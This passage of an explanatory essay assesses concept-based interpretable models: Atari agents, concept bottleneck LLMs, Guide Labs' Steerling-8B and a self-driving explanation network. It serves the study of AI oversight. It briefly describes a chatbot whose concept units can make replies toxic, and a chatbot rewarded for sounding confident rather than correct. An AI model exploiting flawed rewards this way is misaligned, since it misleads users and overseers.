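The table gives average scores in six of the nine games. "Guided" agents had concepts removed and, in some games, extra rewards.

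| Game | Concept agent | Guided concept agent | Deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |

Delfosse and colleagues describe the concept agents as at least on par with the deep agents in every game. That is roughly right, although guidance made the concept agent worse than the deep agent at Boxing. The deep agents may also have been weak. The same learning method scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix on an older version of the games. Those scores aren't directly comparable, because the older version doesn't repeat actions at random and the researchers limited the size of rewards when training on it. But they suggest that a better-tuned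 deep agent could have beaten the concept agents in some games.

The researchers left out a side channel so that people could understand the agent's decisions. As a result, the agent can only use the information in the list. In Ms. Pac-Man, a player has to find a way through a maze, but a list of objects and distances doesn't describe the walls.

### Language models with a concept layer

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) began with text classification, which is close to the tasks that bottleneck models already do. They asked ChatGPT to propose concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. A smaller model then scored how similar each text was to each concept, and they used these scores as the concept labels. The bottleneck model was one to five percentage points less accurate than a black-box model.

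They closed the gap by correcting the labels. If ChatGPT had proposed a concept for one class, they set that concept's label to zero in every text from another class. This raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%, compared with 97.8% for the black box. On the other three datasets, the model came within about half a point of the black box or beat it slightly. But the correction makes the concept labels depend on the class. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, its label is zero in every positive review, including one that complains about the prices. The model can therefore learn to score "overpriced" partly by whether the review is negative, much as class-level labels let a model predict a bird's tail from its head.

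Sun and colleagues switched off the concept "overpriced" to show that a user could remove a subjective consideration. This changed the classifier's predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. According to another language model, the reviewers had called something overpriced in 79% of these, so the concept mostly matched its name. However, the classifier had been right about 98% of reviews before the change, so most of these 2,726 probably did have bad ratings. Removing a consideration that someone finds unfair can make predictions less accurate, and a developer has to decide whether removing it matters more than accuracy.

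Writing text is harder because no short list of concepts can determine the next word. The researchers therefore added a layer of unlabelled units alongside the concept units in Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model uses both layers to predict the next word, so the unlabelled units are a side channel. The concept labels were the datasets' own categories, such as "sport" and "business" for news articles.

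To keep the side channel of unlabelled units from carrying the same concepts, they trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from those units, while training the units to make the classifier's predictions as even as possible across the categories. They then tested control by setting one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, and using a separate classifier to check whether the new text fitted the chosen category. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower perplexity means more fluent text.

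| Dataset | Steering success, by chance | Without the extra training | With it | Perplexity, concept model | Perplexity, black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 50% | 57% | 82% | 116 | 85 |
| Yelp | 50% | 69% | 95% | 13 | 7 |
| AG News | 25% | 52% | 85% | 18 | 13 |
| DBpedia | 7% | 21% | 76% | 38 | 42 |

The extra training made the concept units much more effective. Without it, the model could get the same information from the side channel and respond less to its concepts. The side channel may still hold some of that information in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity too small to matter, because broken text has a perplexity of around 500. On Yelp, though, the concept model's perplexity was about twice the black box's.

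They also built a chatbot with four concept units. Two detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and the other two make the reply harmless or toxic. The chatbot recognised harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy on test data, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91% of the time. A developer could use these units to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, but anyone who controls them can also make the replies toxic.

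### A model trained on 33,000 concepts

The company Guide Labs applied the idea on a much larger scale in an 8-billion-parameter language model released in February 2026. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), proposes controlling concepts directly instead of using thousands of safety training examples. The company's June technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how the model works.

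A language model read 44 million short passages and attached about 500 million free-form tags to them. The company grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and had the language model name the rest. This produced about 33,600 concepts, and the company added short lists of concepts for tone, demographic groups and alignment. A smaller model then labelled 11 billion passages with these concepts.

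People checked only samples. In one test, nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. They judged that 55% of the lists formed a recognisable concept and 17% did not. In another, annotators rated how well names fitted such lists, giving the machine's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50. Most of the names therefore make sense, but these tests did not check whether individual passages had the right labels. On unseen passages, a language model rated the relevance of the predicted concepts at 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant the concept was at least minimally present.

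Just before the model predicts a word, it has a list of numbers h that summarises the text so far. Steerling splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of learned directions for the labelled concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for a much larger set of unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. The score of each possible next word is a linear function of h, so it is the sum of the contributions of each concept and ε. These contributions can be calculated exactly. For example, the concept "football" might add 2.1 to the score of the word "goal".

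Unlike a bottleneck, this layer doesn't block any information from reaching the output in normal use. The remainder ε is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts always add up to the original h. Guide Labs relies on training to move information into the concepts, for example by randomly dropping parts of ε. It reports that the concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to the output. But that figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much a prediction depends on the concepts that were labelled from the start.

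The labels are also loose about location. They apply to a whole passage, and training treats a concept as present if the model detects it at any word:

p(passage) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With word-level probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the passage gets a probability of 0.93. The model can detect the concept at whichever word is easiest, which may not be the word that expresses it.

Guide Labs reports that Steerling's average score on standard benchmarks is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. The company's smaller experiments isolate it by training matching models with and without the concept layer. They found no sign that any performance loss from the layer grows with scale, and larger runs were better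 at predicting their concept labels. The largest of these runs used about 1/250 of the computing power used to train Steerling, so the results are encouraging evidence about small models, but applying them to large ones requires extrapolation.

A user steers the model by adding a concept's direction to the model's internal numbers or subtracting it. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that users can combine several concepts this way. But subtracting a concept also raises the scores of words negatively linked to it. When the researchers subtracted a concept for publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They fixed this by lowering only the scores of words positively linked to the concept.

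Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies these tools to a prompt that led the model to produce instructions for explosive devices. The company finds the concepts that contributed most to the output, along with training documents that resemble it, then suppresses those concepts while the model runs. The resemblance doesn't establish that a document caused the output.

This repair is quick compared with retraining, but most of the concepts describe a text's topic. A bomb recipe and a safety guide for quarry workers can share the concept "explosives", so suppressing it could spoil both. Developers want the model to act on something closer to "this would help someone hurt people", which depends on more than the topic.

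A post on the forum site GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic objection that training a model's internal activations to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the named concepts don't drive its decisions. This is too strong if taken literally, because each concept's contribution is part of the calculation, and changing it changes the output. The objection is more plausible as a concern that the concepts' names could mislead. Guide Labs itself gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A reader would misunderstand that concept's contribution even though it was measured exactly.

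### Telling drivers what a car has noticed

The concepts in a self-driving car can be useful even if nobody edits them. Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional built the Concept-Wrapper Network, which translates the decisions of a car's planning software into phrases such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". They published it in *Nature* in September 2026. Zewe (2026) reports in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that the network leaves the car's driving performance unchanged.

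The researchers tested it on a private track with safety drivers, who sit in the car and take over if something goes wrong. The drivers predicted the car's behaviour more accurately when they had the explanations. A larger simulation study with non-experts had similar results.

This use differs from the email and sparrow studies, where people had to find the right answer themselves. A safety driver needs to know what the car will do next, including when it is about to do something wrong. If the car brakes on an empty road while reporting a stopped vehicle, the driver learns that it has misread the scene and can be ready to take over. Zewe also describes the explanations as feedback for engineers looking for faults. For alignment, the explanations let people detect when a system is acting on a wrong consideration, but correcting it takes a separate step.

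### When the important concept has no label

A concept layer can only show considerations that somebody thought to label. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that the expert knowledge and labour that labelling requires have limited the use of these models. Machine labelling solves the labour problem, as Steerling's 11 billion labelled passages show, but it helps less with choosing the concepts. Only eight of Steerling's 33,732 labels are in the category that Guide Labs calls alignment-relevant, while science accounts for 38% of the concepts. The list reflects the training text, and the considerations that worry developers most may be rare in that text or hard to recognise from a short passage, as with lies, which often look just like true statements.

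Even when a concept has labels, its score is trained to predict what the labeller would mark. If GPT-4o mistakes confident wrong answers for correct ones, a reward model trained on its judgements will give such answers high "correctness" scores. Training a chatbot to raise that score then rewards it for sounding confident. This makes the problem worse than in an x-ray classifier, because x-rays don't change in response to the classifier's scores. Li and Huai's method measures how uncertain a language model's labels are and takes this into account in training. That should help with labels that are detectably unreliable, but not with errors that the people checking the labels would also make. The problem hardly arises in Pong, where the paddle's position can be read directly from the game's memory.

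A capable model may also need concepts that people have never named, and the usual solution is to add unlabelled units. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that automatically generating longer lists of concepts can't remove the need for these units, because such methods require concepts that someone can express in words and a general-purpose model that already understands the subject. This seems right for accuracy. For alignment, however, unlabelled units are a problem because the model can use them to represent a harmful consideration that has no label, which is the kind a person would most want to find. Delfosse and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving those units out, which works for Pong but fails for a maze.

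Another reply, from Guide Labs, is to let the model learn its own concepts and name them afterwards. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of these, including one that responds to British spelling, one to the word "you" in six languages, and one to broken characters. These are real regularities that nobody had asked the model to learn. But they are easy to recognise from examples, so they don't show whether people could name a concept that is new to them.

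### Compared with finding features after training

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained on the internal activations of a finished model. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large dictionary, and people or language models then name the features by looking at the texts that trigger them. The method needs no concept labels and can find features that nobody had listed. Researchers have used it to find features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for behaviour relevant to safety.

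The drawback is that the finished model was never trained to use those features. Guide Labs cites evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that random autoencoders do as well as trained ones on some tests. As with a linear probe, researchers still have to check that the model relies on a feature by changing the feature and watching the output. Guide Labs sells the alternative, so its account of the weaknesses is not neutral.

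A labelled concept is named before training, and its score can be compared with a label. This makes it possible to measure how often the score for "overpriced" is wrong. A feature found after training can't be checked this way until somebody labels examples for it. Steerling's unlabelled concepts contribute directly to the output, unlike an autoencoder's features, but their names are guesses made after training and also need to be checked against labelled examples.
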